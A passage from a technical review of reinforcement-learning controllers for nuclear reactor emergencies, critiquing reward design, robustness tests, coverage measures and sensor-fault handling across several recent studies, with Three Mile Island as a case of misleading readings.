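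r₂ = 1000(1 − d/5) when d < 5 and the rate is at or below the target

r₃ = 1000(1 − d/5)³ when d < 5 and the rate is at or below the target

r₄ = 1000 when d < 0.05

and zero in all other cases. A controller cooling 1 °C per hour too slowly earns 800, 800, 512 and 0 respectively. If it cools 1 °C per hour too fast, it still earns 800 under the first reward but nothing under the others.

Such rewards can be rare early in training, so the team used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed episode as if its result had been the goal. A run that settled at 40 °C per hour becomes a successful example of cooling at that rate. After training, the team ran each controller ten times under nominal conditions, then repeated the tests with noise on the auxiliary feedwater flow signal.

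| Reward | Overshoot ratio (%) | Mean squared error | Mean squared error with noise | Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same on both sides of the target | 61.54 | 9.51 | 9.65 | 1.51 |
| 2. Nothing above the target | 10.91 | 8.76 | 8.92 | 1.87 |
| 3. Nothing above, steeper near the target | 17.49 | 4.25 | 4.31 | 1.43 |
| 4. Only within 0.05 of the target | 19.19 | 10.16 | 10.39 | 2.26 |

The first reward treats fast and slow errors alike, and the controller trained with it had an overshoot ratio of 61.54%, not far from the 50% expected of an unbiased controller. Training probably worked as intended, and the fault lay in the reward. Withholding the reward above the target cut the ratio sharply, but even the best controller overshot more than 10% of the time by this measure.

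More training might not help much, because under the second and third rewards a moment above the limit costs no more than a moment 5 °C per hour below it. Suppose that a controller's cooling rate fluctuates around its aim in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C per hour. If it aims m below the limit, lowering the aim further costs a little reward most of the time but avoids losing all of it some of the time. Under the second reward, the best compromise satisfies

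φ(m) = Φ(m)/5

where φ is the height of the bell curve at m and Φ is the area to the left of m. The solution is m ≈ 1.3, and the controller then exceeds the limit about 10% of the time. The third reward drops more steeply just below the target, which moves the best aim to about 0.8 below the limit and raises the excess to about 21%. The size of the fluctuation is an assumption, and a larger one would raise both figures. Still, this simple model puts the two rewards in the same order as the experiment, and in it even a perfectly trained controller breaks the limit regularly.

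The overshoot ratios are hard to interpret because Seoung and colleagues do not define the denominator. With ten runs, the share of runs that overshot would be a multiple of 10%. The reported ratios are not, so they must have counted something else, probably time steps. They also do not report how far or for how long the rate exceeded the limit, and ten minutes at 56 °C per hour would be much less serious for the vessel than ten minutes at 90 °C per hour.

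They prefer the third reward because it gives the smallest error, typically about 2 °C per hour compared with 3 for the others. That is the right choice if staying close to the target matters most. If 55.6 °C per hour is a hard limit, the second reward did better, though its controller would still need a lower target. If the third controller's target were 50 °C per hour, the limit would be above the target by 2.7 times its typical error. Assuming normally distributed errors, the cooldown rate would then exceed the limit well under 1% of the time. The lower target would lengthen the cooldown by about ten minutes.

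The noise test is weak evidence of robustness. The increases in error differ by less than one percentage point, and Seoung and colleagues report neither the strength of the noise nor the spread among the ten runs, so the ranking could be due to chance. They also do not report whether noise increased the overshoot. The policy may make little use of the feedwater reading. Noise on the coolant temperature would be a harder test, because the controller has to calculate the cooling rate from changes in temperature. If two readings each have an independent error of about 0.5 °C, a rate calculated from them is off by about 1.4 °C per hour when they are 30 minutes apart, and by about 8.5 °C per hour when they are five minutes apart.

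### Letting a second network choose the reward

Designing a reward by hand for each new priority is slow. In *Adaptive Reward Shaping via Meta Reinforcement Learning for NPP Aggressive Cooldown Control*, Seoung and Lee (2026) therefore trained one network to control the plant while a second learned to adjust its reward. The controller's only inputs are the cooling rate averaged over the last 30 minutes and the target rate, again 55.6 °C per hour. It sets the position of the atmospheric dump valve every 12 seconds. Training used ten copies of the Compact Nuclear Simulator in parallel.

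In each four-hour episode, a leak of 5.2 cm², about an inch across, opens after one minute, and the controller starts four minutes later. In the APR1400 simulations, a break of that size with no cooldown took almost five hours to damage the core. The plants differ, but a controller that starts this early is probably under little time pressure.

The user decides how much to penalise tracking error and overshoot. If e is the cooling rate minus the target, the basic reward is

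r = −w₁e² − w₂·max(0, e)², with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Because the weights add up to one, the penalty for cooling too fast is always e². The choice of weights changes only the penalty for cooling too slowly, which is w₁e².

Seoung and Lee tried six weightings and measured the last ten episodes of each. For the five with w₁ between 0.2 and 1, the mean squared error stayed between 78 and 82. Overshoot, now measured by the squared excess instead of a percentage, stayed between 0.31 and 0.36. They conclude that overshoot falls once w₂ reaches 0.6, but the change from 0.356 ± 0.049 to 0.342 ± 0.060 is much smaller than the reported variation.

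Setting w₁ = 0 removes the penalty for cooling too slowly. The overshoot fell to zero, but the squared error rose to 1,533, equivalent to cooling at a steady rate of about 16 °C per hour. At that rate, cooling from 260 °C to 177 °C would take about five hours. The formal requirements in the previous section have a worse form of this problem, because a controller could meet them by never starting the cooldown.

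Even the ordinary errors are much larger than in the 2025 study. This may be partly because a 30-minute average takes time to reach 55.6 °C per hour. Holding that rate for the rest of the episode would lower the coolant temperature by about 218 °C, from Lee's normal 309 °C to below 100 °C, and releasing steam to the atmosphere cannot cool it that far. The error figures therefore presumably cover only part of the episode, but the paper does not specify which.

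The second network's reward includes an added term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a bonus that peaks at a chosen cooling rate. The controller gains a state's bonus when it enters that state and loses it when it leaves, so over a long episode almost everything cancels except the bonus for the first state, which the controller's actions cannot change. Seoung and Lee cite a 1999 proof that this kind of term leaves the best policy unchanged, so the term can only make that policy easier or harder to learn.

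Seoung and Lee report one puzzling result. With weights that favoured safety, the second network sometimes placed the peak at 50.3 °C per hour and sometimes at 59.7, which is above the limit. They present these as two control philosophies operators could choose between. If the theorem applies, a fully trained controller should behave the same under both. If the behaviour did differ, either training was incomplete or the constant changes to the bonus violated the theorem's assumptions. Either way, a plant should not offer its operators an option that aims above a safety limit.

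### Faults in small and marine reactors

Researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) study abnormal operation, in which a fault disturbs a running reactor and may lead to a trip. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Resilient Autonomous Operation for SMR Abnormal Conditions*, attribute 157 of 183 unplanned trips in South Korea since 2000 to such situations. They study small modular reactors because three operators may have to supervise four or more of them from one control room.

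In *Developing a Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous SMR Abnormal Operations*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) tested an early prototype on a simulated drain valve stuck between 50% and 100% open, which slowly drains the pressuriser. The controller adjusted a single valve, which adds water, every five seconds and kept the level near its target of 43%. They call this a proof of concept, partly because they had not yet added the planned mechanism for blocking unsuitable actions.

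Kim and Kim then divided the work among several learned controllers, called agents, each responsible for one plant function. Six of the 22 planned agents were active. A manager agent with 20 inputs set targets for five worker agents with 5 to 12 inputs each, and the workers moved valves in steps of 2% or switched equipment on and off. The simulator, a teaching tool that the IAEA distributes, became unstable when run faster than about twice real time, so Kim and Kim ran ten copies at once for about 230,000 training steps.

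Kim and Kim trained the agents on two faults, a ruptured heat exchanger tube and a weakening feedwater pump, and varied how severe each fault was and how quickly it developed. In the runs they show, the agents started a pump in response to the pump fault and opened a bypass valve in response to the rupture, and the flows then returned towards normal or steadied. Kim and Kim give no success rates and describe the results as qualitative.

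Kim and Kim's agents are meant to restore functions without diagnosing the fault, much as operators do with a symptom-based procedure. The main promise of this approach is that it could handle faults nobody anticipated, but Kim and Kim did not test the agents on any fault other than the two used in training.

*Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) looks at a submarine reactor that has lost a coolant pump. Shutting down the reactor protects it but can endanger the submarine, so the team, from the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce, tried to keep some power available while density differences alone moved the coolant.

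The simulated system was a simple loop with two legs, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters that stood in for the reactor. The temperature limit in the plotted policies was 338 K (about 65 °C), so the loop was far from reactor conditions. The controller received the loop's tilt and three successive temperatures from each leg, then chose which of the eight heaters to switch on. The reward was the number of heaters in use, minus a penalty whenever the temperature reached the limit.

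The controller brought the temperature below the limit, or kept it there, from a range of starting temperatures and angles. When the team tilted the loop by 35° and then damaged a heat exchanger, the controller switched heaters off. The team also trained a version with errors of up to 1 K in its temperature readings, using a method that picks the errors likely to make the policy's choice of action least certain. In tests, once the initial transient had passed, this version kept the temperature below the limit with errors of 4 K, but larger errors pushed the temperature over it.

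That noise test is more informative than the one on the cooldown controller because Montana and colleagues added noise to a reading that the controller clearly depends on, stated how much they added, and increased it until the controller failed.

They also trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the policy. The tree used only the two current temperatures and matched up to 97% of the policy's choices. It showed that the policy would turn on all the heaters if one leg were very hot and the other cold. The two temperatures never drift that far apart in the simulated loop, so the policy had never been penalized for this choice.

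### When to start containment spray

A controller may also have to decide when to act, as the crew does before an aggressive cooldown. In *Preliminary Study on the Application of Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025), the controller must choose when to start spraying water into the containment building to lower its pressure. The scenario, from a stress test of Hanul 3 and 4, is a severe accident, which the emergency procedures no longer cover. It combines a long loss of power with the loss of the plant's normal means of removing heat. The only safety equipment left is the spray pump and a steam-driven feedwater pump.

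The Hanyang University team ran an accident simulation code for 2,320 cases, covering every combination of eight battery lifetimes, 29 spray times and ten amounts of available water. They trained a neural network to imitate the code because training the controller directly on the code would have been too slow. The controller earned 1 point for every 15 minutes that passed, 120 for starting the spray and 200 if the containment survived all 72 hours. It lost 200 points if the containment failed.

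One team trained two algorithms for 20,000 episodes each. Advantage actor-critic finished with a reward of 87 and proximal policy optimisation with 75, and the team recommends advantage actor-critic where quick decisions matter. However, the 12-point difference is far smaller than the standard deviations of 253 and 224.

The scores are poor. An episode in which the containment survives earns almost 490 points from elapsed time and the survival bonus alone, while an early failure subtracts nearly 200. An average of 87 therefore means that the containment survived in at most about two-fifths of the episodes. Some of the failures may have come from deliberate exploration during training, but the paper does not report how often the final policies saved the containment or when they started the spray.

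### Comparison with conventional control

The direct comparison with conventional control used the start-up task mentioned earlier. In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and PID Controllers*, Lee and colleagues (2022) aimed to verify that learned controllers can overcome the limits of proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers. A PID controller responds to an error's present size, its accumulated size and its rate of change, and three numbers called gains set how strongly it responds to each.

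The task was to form a steam pocket in the pressuriser while holding the pressure near 27 kg/cm² (2.6 MPa), and then to hold the water level at 50%. Training the learned controller took about 2,000 episodes and 84 hours. Lee and colleagues tuned the PID controllers with the Ziegler–Nichols rule, an old method that Korean plants use, and separately with reinforcement learning, using the same kind of reward as for the learned controller. Lee's thesis gives the results.

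| Measure | PID, Ziegler–Nichols | PID, gains tuned by reinforcement learning | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pressure error (kg/cm²) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Minutes to reach the target pressure | 32 | 10 | 10 |
| Average level error (percentage points) | 9.56 | 6.55 | 8.79 |
| Extra minutes to reach the target level | 144 | 38 | 93 |

The learned controller outperforms the Ziegler–Nichols controllers in every comparison. Against the better-tuned controllers, it performs equally well in one comparison and worse in three. Tuning changed the gains greatly. For the drain valve, for example, reinforcement learning raised the gain on accumulated error nearly 300 times, from 0.004 to 1.155. Comparing a learned controller only with a poorly tuned PID controller can easily overstate its advantage.

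The learned controller moved the valves less often and also coordinated them, for instance by closing the drain valve while keeping the filling valve shut. The PID controllers kept both open, draining and filling at once. But reinforcement learning was most useful here for choosing nine gains for three ordinary controllers, which engineers already know how to analyse.

None of the work described here compares a learned controller with a PID controller on the aggressive cooldown, although the comparison would be easy to set up. Seoung and Lee's controller reads one quantity, compares it with a target and moves one valve, as a PID controller does. Bae and colleagues' argument that conventional controllers work poorly with several connected quantities therefore does not apply to it. A PID controller might still perform poorly because of the delay from 30-minute averaging, or because the valve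 passes less steam as the pressure drops. Engineers usually handle such problems by adjusting the gains as conditions change.

Simple alternatives exist for the other tasks too. The KAIST prototype held a tank level with one valve, a standard job for a PID controller, but Kim, Lee and Kim assumed that the existing PID controllers had failed. Each fault in the later KAIST study needed one main action, which a programmer could write as an if-then rule. The Hanyang team could look up the latest successful spray time in the 2,320 cases they had already simulated. In the case they plotted, with an 11-hour battery and a full tank, they found by inspection that the spray had to start before 21 hours.

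Montana and colleagues accept that learned controllers can do worse than conventional ones where engineers have a good mathematical model, but argue that natural circulation is too irregular to model well. They did not test a conventional controller. A decision tree based on two temperatures matches most of the learned policy's choices, so hand-written thresholds might do nearly as well.

The case for using a learned controller is strongest for Lee's loss-of-coolant task, because the controller has to coordinate feedwater, steam release, spray and injection while pressure, level and temperature all affect one another. Lee had already built and tuned PID controllers for the start-up task in the same simulator, but he reports no test of them on the accident.

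## What a successful demonstration does and does not show

Most of the studies in the previous section end with a controller that did its job in a simulator. To get from there to a claim of safety, someone has to accept an argument with four premises:

1. The controller stayed within the plant's limits in the tests.
2. The tests represent the emergencies that the controller would meet.
3. The simulator represents the plant.
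4. The runs are numerous enough to rule out luck.

Published demonstrations usually give evidence for the first premise but little for the rest. Later sections cover the simulator and the number of runs, but even a perfect simulator and unlimited runs would not help if the tests left out the situations in which a plant would need the controller.

### Why emergencies are the hardest case

The designers of an emergency controller have to construct its operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations it would face, from risk models and judgement. The controller operates only after something has broken, and real accidents are too rare to supply a useful sample. A controller for normal operation, by contrast, runs almost entirely in conditions that its designers can record and reproduce in tests.

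Nominal conditions are the accident, equipment state and signals that the designers assumed in training. For a cooldown controller, a small leak with failed high-pressure injection is nominal, although it is an emergency for the plant. The difficulty comes from any other faults present when the controller acts, which are more likely once one fault has occurred.

Suppose the same electrical supply feeds the injection pumps and one auxiliary feedwater pump, and is out of service in one leak in 10,000. A tester might leave out such a rare fault. But if injection fails in one leak in 1,000 for all reasons combined, the lost supply accounts for a tenth (10⁻⁴ / 10⁻³) of the accidents in which the controller would run. These figures are hypothetical, but any shared cause of failure is more common in those accidents than in leaks overall.

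### Four departures from nominal conditions

Conditions can depart from those assumed in training in at least four ways, and they differ in how much the controller can see.

| Departure | Example in a cooldown | What the controller's readings reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Changed target | The crew wants 40 °C per hour instead of 55.6 | The new target, if it is an input |
| Changed accident | A steam generator tube ruptures instead of a pipe | An unfamiliar pattern of pressure and temperature |
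| Unobserved equipment state | A feedwater pump stops, and its flow is not an input | Nothing at first |
| Corrupted signal | A thermometer sticks or drifts | A false picture of the plant |

Seoung and colleagues point out that most earlier demonstrations took place only in the training environment, without systematic tests of changed targets or unobserved equipment states. In their own cooldown study, they added a test with a noisy signal but did not fill those two gaps. Some of the best evidence therefore comes from other control tasks.

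Of the departures from the demonstration, a different target cooling rate is probably the easiest to train for. The cooldown study used hindsight experience replay, so its controller may already have learned to follow several cooling rates. Someone would still have to test this, especially before lowering the target to leave more margin below the limit.

Sudden changes in demand are harder for a learned controller to handle. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, trained networks to adjust the boron in a pressurised water reactor while its power followed demand. The networks learned by imitating an expert program that repeatedly calculates the best action from a model of the plant. They had to keep the axial offset, which measures how unevenly power is split between the core's upper and lower halves, within 5 percentage points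 of a reference value. In one simulation, demand was rising until it suddenly fell about 15 hours in, and the learned controller let the axial offset cross the limit. The same random generator had produced the training and test demands, so the controller failed on the kind of task it had trained for.

Training on varied targets can also reduce precision. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a language model to choose control-rod movements that bring a simulated reactor to a requested power. With a fixed time for reaching the target, the final power was within 1% of the request in 92.0% of runs. With a version that accepted times between 60 and 100 seconds, it was within 1% in only 22.4% of runs, but within 5% in 83.4%.

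There is less evidence on how controllers handle accidents that differ from those in training, and none of the cooldown studies reports a test on a new type of accident. Feedback should help with some differences. For example, if a larger leak makes the coolant cool faster, a controller that measures the cooling rate can close the valve a little. But it cannot correct what it does not measure, such as the radioactive steam that escapes through the same valve after a tube rupture.

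*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar limit in a fusion experiment. The controller worked robustly within the range set by the variation in plasma and hardware conditions during training, but was less precise outside it. This loss of precision is often tolerable in a fusion experiment, but may not be in a reactor cooldown with little margin.

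A controller can perform worse in some conditions than in others even when its training included both. Lee, Roy and colleagues trained one model on two starting positions of the control rods, the usual one and a mirrored one, and gave it those positions as inputs. It came within 5% of the requested power in 99.6% of runs from the usual start and 90.3% from the mirrored start. The share of runs that missed by more than 10% rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. They attribute the gap to the simulated core's geometry, which gives one group of rods more effect per step than the other. The published comparison does not include a model trained without the mirrored start, which would have been a closer test of how a controller handles unexpected conditions.

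A controller can take the wrong action even when all its readings are correct, if those readings omit the state of relevant equipment. A controller like the 2026 cooldown controller described earlier receives only the cooling rate and its target. If feedwater stops, the water already in the steam generators keeps boiling, so the cooling rate at first looks normal. As the water runs out, cooling slows, and the controller would probably open the dump valve further, using up the remaining water sooner. A person who could see the feedwater flow would know that the valve was not the problem.

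Tests of corrupted signals mostly use random noise that averages out to zero, as the cooldown study did. Such noise doesn't test for drifting or stuck readings, which could do more harm. If a temperature reading drifts upwards by 5 °C per hour, a controller that keeps the measured cooling rate at 55.6 °C per hour is really cooling the plant at 60.6 °C per hour. If the reading sticks, the calculated cooling rate falls to zero and the controller opens the valve, however fast the plant is cooling.

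### Counting the combinations

These departures can occur together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Take five break sizes, six components that each work or fail, five delays before the cooldown starts, and three states of the temperature sensor (correct, drifting or stuck):

5 × 2⁶ × 5 × 3 = 4,800

Ten runs under nominal conditions cover one of these combinations. Testing all of them is feasible. If each run covers four hours of plant time and the simulator runs ten times faster than real time, the tests would take 80 days on one copy of the simulator, or eight days on ten copies.

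The list is crude because it assumes that every failed component was broken from the start, whereas a pump may stop halfway through the cooldown. If each component can work throughout or fail at any of five times, the count rises to 5 × 6⁶ × 5 × 3, or about 3.5 million. The list also samples only five values each of break size and delay, which are continuous.

Coverage measures show how much of such a list the tests have reached. The simplest is the fraction of combinations tested. Full pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of settings, such as the largest break with a stuck sensor, appear together in at least one run. For the 4,800 combinations, 25 well-chosen runs are enough. This is an efficient way to find failures that need two conditions at once, but it can easily miss those that need three. For example, there are 50 ways to combine a break size, a delay and the state of one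 feedwater pump. Each run tests one of them, so 25 runs leave at least half untested.

Testers can also weight each combination by its probability. A small set of tests may then cover most of the operational profile, and far more of it than a large set of rare cases. The weights are least certain for rare multiple failures, where they matter most for an emergency controller. The share of program lines executed, a measure used in ordinary software testing, is almost useless for a neural network because every input passes through the same multiplications, so a single run can execute every line.

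All these measures depend on which conditions were listed for testing. Tests can reach 100% coverage and still omit a ruptured tube if nobody listed one. The controller may also pass at two neighbouring break sizes and fail at one between them, perhaps because the passive tanks start injecting at a moment it handles badly. A high coverage figure is therefore useful only if the list includes the conditions that matter and the controller behaves smoothly between the tested points.

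### What an average can hide

Even in a well-chosen scenario, the score may not show whether the controller stayed within limits. Suppose the pressure must never fall more than 0.4 MPa below its target during a three-hour cooldown. One controller keeps the pressure 0.05 MPa off target for all but two minutes, when the pressure drops to 0.5 MPa below target. Another keeps it 0.15 MPa off target throughout. The first controller has a root-mean-square error of about 0.07 MPa, half that of the second, but only the first broke the limit.

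The same thing happened in the load-following study, in which Beja-Battais and colleagues ran four learned controllers for 1,000 simulated periods of 48 hours each. Some used one shared network for all the inputs, while others processed slow, fast and external quantities separately.

| Learned controller | Relative difference from the expert's actions | Runs within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared processing | 0.0080 | 94.1% |
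| Shared processing, larger network | 0.0098 | 92.2% |
| Separate processing | 0.0078 | 97.8% |
| Separate processing, with an extra training term | 0.0068 | 95.3% |

The controller closest to the expert broke the limit in 47 runs, compared with 22 for a less accurate one. That gap is about three times its standard error, so the choice of test runs probably does not explain it, though retraining the networks might change the order. Accuracy was still a rough guide, since the least accurate controller had the most violations, but it failed as a way to choose between the best two, which is the choice a designer would face. In the cooldown study, too, the most accurate controller did not overshoot the least.

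Beja-Battais and colleagues also used each network only to supply a first guess to the expert program, which then calculated the final action. Three of the four networks now had no violations in 1,000 runs, and the fourth had violations in 0.4% of runs. The expert program took about 15% less time with the guesses than without them. The networks had not changed, so a test result applies to the whole system tested and may not hold for the network alone.

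Counting violations treats a brief, tiny excursion the same as a large one. Beja-Battais and colleagues regard this problem as secondary for their task and say that most violations were small. Both size and duration matter for a reactor vessel, so a cooldown test should report the number of failed runs, the worst value in each run, and the time spent beyond each limit.

### Pass-or-fail gates on eight scenarios

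Ibrahim and Lim (2025), in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, try to replace average scores with stricter evidence. They set pass marks, or gates, in advance, and failing any one disqualifies a controller. They claim the framework turns a controller's behaviour into "licensing-grade proof".

Ibrahim and Lim tested a soft actor-critic controller that moves the steam valve feeding the turbine as electricity demand changes. They compared it with a PID controller and a fuzzy-logic controller, which uses graded rules such as "if the error is large, move the valve a lot". An automatic search had tuned both of these on the test scenarios. Each controller ran once through eight ten-minute scenarios, which included load changes, sensor noise and a sequence of faults. To pass every gate, a controller had to spend no time in an unsafe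 state, keep turbine overspeed to at most 5%, and meet limits on a combined severity score and on how far the plant strayed from demand. Ibrahim and Lim report that the learned controller passed every gate, while the others failed some in the hardest scenarios.

Setting the pass criteria in advance is good practice because it stops a designer from choosing the most flattering measure afterwards. The comparison with tuned conventional controllers is better than most, but the tests support a much weaker claim than the one made.

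In the simplified plant model, Ibrahim and Lim set the effect of temperature on the chain reaction to zero and fixed the temperature of the heat sink, so the valve cannot change the reactor's power or temperature in the published equations. At the model's full thermal power of 1,000 MW, the fuel settles at 820 °C whatever the controller does, so every controller passes the 1,500 °C gate. The valve cannot affect the grid frequency in the published equations either, but the reported frequencies differ slightly between controllers. The simulation may therefore include a connection that the paper does not describe.

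Other gates are very loose. The frequency gate is at 49 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, but the median low points were around 58.9 Hz, so the frequency could have fallen about ten times as far without failing the gate. The reference load change is 24 MW, only 4% of the plant's 600 MW output. The demand-following gate uses an average, so a controller that ignored this change for a minute would still pass if it tracked demand perfectly for the other nine minutes. Noise on the frequency signal never exceeds 0.005 Hz, a quarter of the reward's threshold for calm.

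Ibrahim and Lim call the scenarios adversarial, but they chose them in advance rather than searching for conditions that would make this controller fail. They also trained the controller on most of the same scenario types. In a supplementary check at 80% power, the learned controller's mean overall score was about 0.78, below the framework's minimum of 0.90, yet they report that it passed all gates at both power levels.

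Ibrahim and Lim argue that each scenario needs only one run because the simulation is deterministic and a repeat would give the same result. One run does settle what happens in that exact scenario, but it cannot show with certainty what would happen with a slightly larger load change or a stuck valve. They want evidence "beyond any statistical doubt", yet a deterministic simulator does not remove uncertainty about which situation the plant will face. They leave sensor dropouts, stuck valves, formal proofs and measures of scenario coverage to future work. Their framework is a useful template for recording tests and applying pass marks, but its results fall well short of proof that a controller is fit for a licence, even for load-following.

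### Two thousand runs of one manoeuvre

The rod-control study by Lee, Roy and colleagues uses thousands of runs of a narrow task. Their language model, with 360 million weights, learned from simulated examples without reinforcement learning. Given a target power, it outputs a final position, start time and speed for each of two groups of control rods. The simulator then carries out the command and returns the final power.

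The team trained versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and ran each in 2,000 new cases.

| Training examples | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Runs that missed by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

This is strong evidence that more examples improved performance on this task. The tests are "closed-loop" only in that the simulator carries out the command. The model receives no readings while the power is changing, so it cannot correct its command. The score also excludes the path the power takes, so a run that overshot badly before settling would count as a success. A cooldown test scored this way would pass a controller that reached 177 °C by cooling at twice the permitted rate.

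The failures behind the 97.4% average were concentrated in a few conditions. The best version missed the 5% band in 53 runs, and 52 of those were among the only 75 runs in which it moved both groups of rods at once. It succeeded in every medium and large power change but in only 86% of changes smaller than 10%. Small changes must have made up roughly a fifth of the tests. If they had made up half, the same model's overall success rate would have been about 93%. The average therefore depends on the mix of tests, and nobody knows the right mix for emergencies.

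The paper also gives the worst error as under 2%, which cannot be right if 53 runs missed by more than 5%. It also conflicts with the 99th percentile error of 7.22% reported elsewhere in the paper. This mistake is serious because the worst cases matter more to a safety claim than the average error of 0.61%.

The team compared the model with simple proportional rules, which also issued a single command without feedback. A rule with one setting succeeded in 40.7% of runs, and a rule with six settings for different power changes succeeded in 75.8%. The better rule failed mostly on large power reductions, where moving its main group of rods further had little effect. A rule that used both groups might have come much closer to the model's success rate.

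Lee, Roy and colleagues distinguish performance on the tested task, robustness across cases drawn from the same distribution, and safety for deployment, and claim only the first two. Deployment would also require evidence about sensor faults, degraded equipment and conditions outside the training range, as well as a fallback and human supervision.

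## How a learned controller can fail during an accident

A learned controller can fail even when its sensors, computer and network all work as designed, because the readings leave out something important or its training rewarded the wrong action. Few tests of nuclear controllers have looked for such failures, so most of the evidence comes from reactor incidents in which people were misled and from learned controllers in other fields.

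### Different accidents with the same readings

A policy can respond only to the readings it receives, so if two plant states produce identical readings but need different actions, it will be wrong in at least one. More training on the same inputs cannot fix this, because it only pushes the policy towards the action that suits the more common state. Engineers call such a problem partially observable. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* treats fusion control as partially observable because some properties of the plasma are rarely available in real time.

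The best-known reactor example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve on top of the pressuriser stuck open. Anderson (1986), in *Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications*, reconstructed how the pressuriser's water level behaved. Normally the pressuriser is the only part of the primary circuit that contains steam, so its water level shows how much coolant the whole circuit holds. About five minutes into the accident, the rest of the circuit reached boiling point. Steam then took up space there, while water flowed into the pressuriser towards the open valve.

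The level went off the top of the scale at about six minutes, then stayed around 90% or more of full scale for over an hour, although coolant was still escaping. The operators tried to lower it by cutting injection and draining more water, and they did not close a backup valve to stop the leak until 139 minutes into the accident. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by a local campaign group, reports that over a third of the coolant was lost in the first 100 minutes.

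The level gauges were accurate to about 4% of their range. All three readings agreed to within about 2% when operators called them up at 43 minutes. Comparing duplicate sensors, the usual check for a faulty one, would not have revealed a problem.

The five physical readings in Lee's emergency controller might have been enough to distinguish this accident from one with a full circuit, but this is analysis that nobody has tested. From about 30 minutes, the pressure at Three Mile Island stayed near 7 MPa, where water boils at 285 °C. A full circuit at the same pressure would be cooler than that. The policy receives both pressure and average coolant temperature, so it could in principle detect boiling.

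The policy's inputs did not show how much coolant was left. While water boils, the pressure fixes the temperature, so the temperature reading adds nothing to the pressure reading, and the pressuriser level no longer tracks the amount of coolant. The other two inputs, steam generator pressure and level, describe the secondary side. As steam built up at Three Mile Island, the signal from neutron detectors outside the core rose and the measured flow around the circuit fell, but the policy receives neither measurement. Its inputs also omit the core exit temperature and the state of the relief valve, which Lee lists among the plant's pressure-control equipment.

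The policy might even repeat the operators' mistake. Lee let it use the injection pump to control pressuriser level, which had to stay between 20% and 76%. If the policy had learned to lower a high level by stopping the pump, it would do so here too.

Memory could help the emergency policy, which receives only the present readings, because the time spent boiling gives some indication of how much coolant has been lost. For a different task, raising reactor power, Lee used a network that received ten samples covering five minutes. He compared four types of network on part of that task, where each had to keep the plant within limits for 600 seconds. After 6,500 training episodes, a network with memory lasted the full 600 seconds, while a plain network lasted less than 250. A second design with memory did no better than the plain one, so memory alone doesn't guarantee success. Five minutes of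 memory would also be too short for a loss that builds up over an hour. Adding a reading that follows the coolant inventory, such as vessel level, is probably the simpler remedy.

### Readings outside the training range

Even when the inputs contain the right information, the policy may never have learned to use it. Lee's training episodes ended when the plant left a band whose lower limit is meant to prevent boiling, so his policy's training included almost no boiling in the circuit. At Three Mile Island, boiling began about five minutes into the accident, and a small leak without injection can also cause it once the reactor has tripped.

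The network would still return five valid commands, because it multiplies and adds its inputs and then maps each valve result into the range from closed to fully open. An extreme reading often pushes the result to one end of that range, so an arbitrary command can look decisive.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK nuclear regulator, warns that unexpected behaviour is more likely on inputs that the training data represents poorly. It gives the failure of other components as an example, and an emergency controller operates only after something has failed. Adelard also notes that a trained model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs. This is most concerning for images and other very large inputs. The input space of a policy with 17 inputs is easier to search, but still too large to test completely.

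Designers could let training episodes continue, with a penalty, after the plant leaves the band, so that the policy learns to recover. But retraining to fix one weakness can change the policy's response to every other input, so designers would have to repeat the earlier tests. A separate program can also check for unfamiliar readings while the controller runs.

### Sensors that are consistently wrong

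Random noise is the easiest sensor fault to tolerate because it averages out. If every reading has a fixed error b and a random error of typical size σ, the average of n readings has an error of about

b ± σ/√n

With b = 3 °C and σ = 0.5 °C, averaging 100 readings reduces the random error to 0.05 °C but leaves the 3 °C offset unchanged. Good results with noisy readings are therefore little evidence of how a controller will handle other faults. The controller in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* (2020) performed well despite large random errors in its pressure readings, even when it had been trained without them.

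*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) gives a less encouraging result for soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind the cooldown controller described above. The performance of simulated robots deteriorated rapidly when one sensor became noisy, reported only zeros, or stuck at a large constant value. Training with noise on that sensor helped because the policy learned to ignore it. The sensor carried no useful information for the task, so ignoring it did no harm, but a cooldown controller needs the coolant temperature reading.

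A drifting or frozen temperature reading makes the controller cool at the wrong rate, as the previous section described. Other temperature faults have different effects, because the controller responds to changes in the reading.

| Fault | Calculated cooling rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias of 3 °C | Correct, because the error cancels | The end point and the distance from boiling are wrong by 3 °C |
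| Lag of two minutes | Correct when steady, late after a change | At 55 °C per hour, the reading is 1.8 °C too high |
| Lost signal that software replaces with zero | Suddenly very high | The controller closes the dump valve |

Accidents can introduce instrument errors that do not occur in normal operation. *Instrument Setpoint Methodology* (2007), a presentation to the NRC by the reactor vendor AREVA NP, lists separate sensor errors for the harsh environment of an accident. It treats the effects of poor electrical insulation as a bias rather than as random error.

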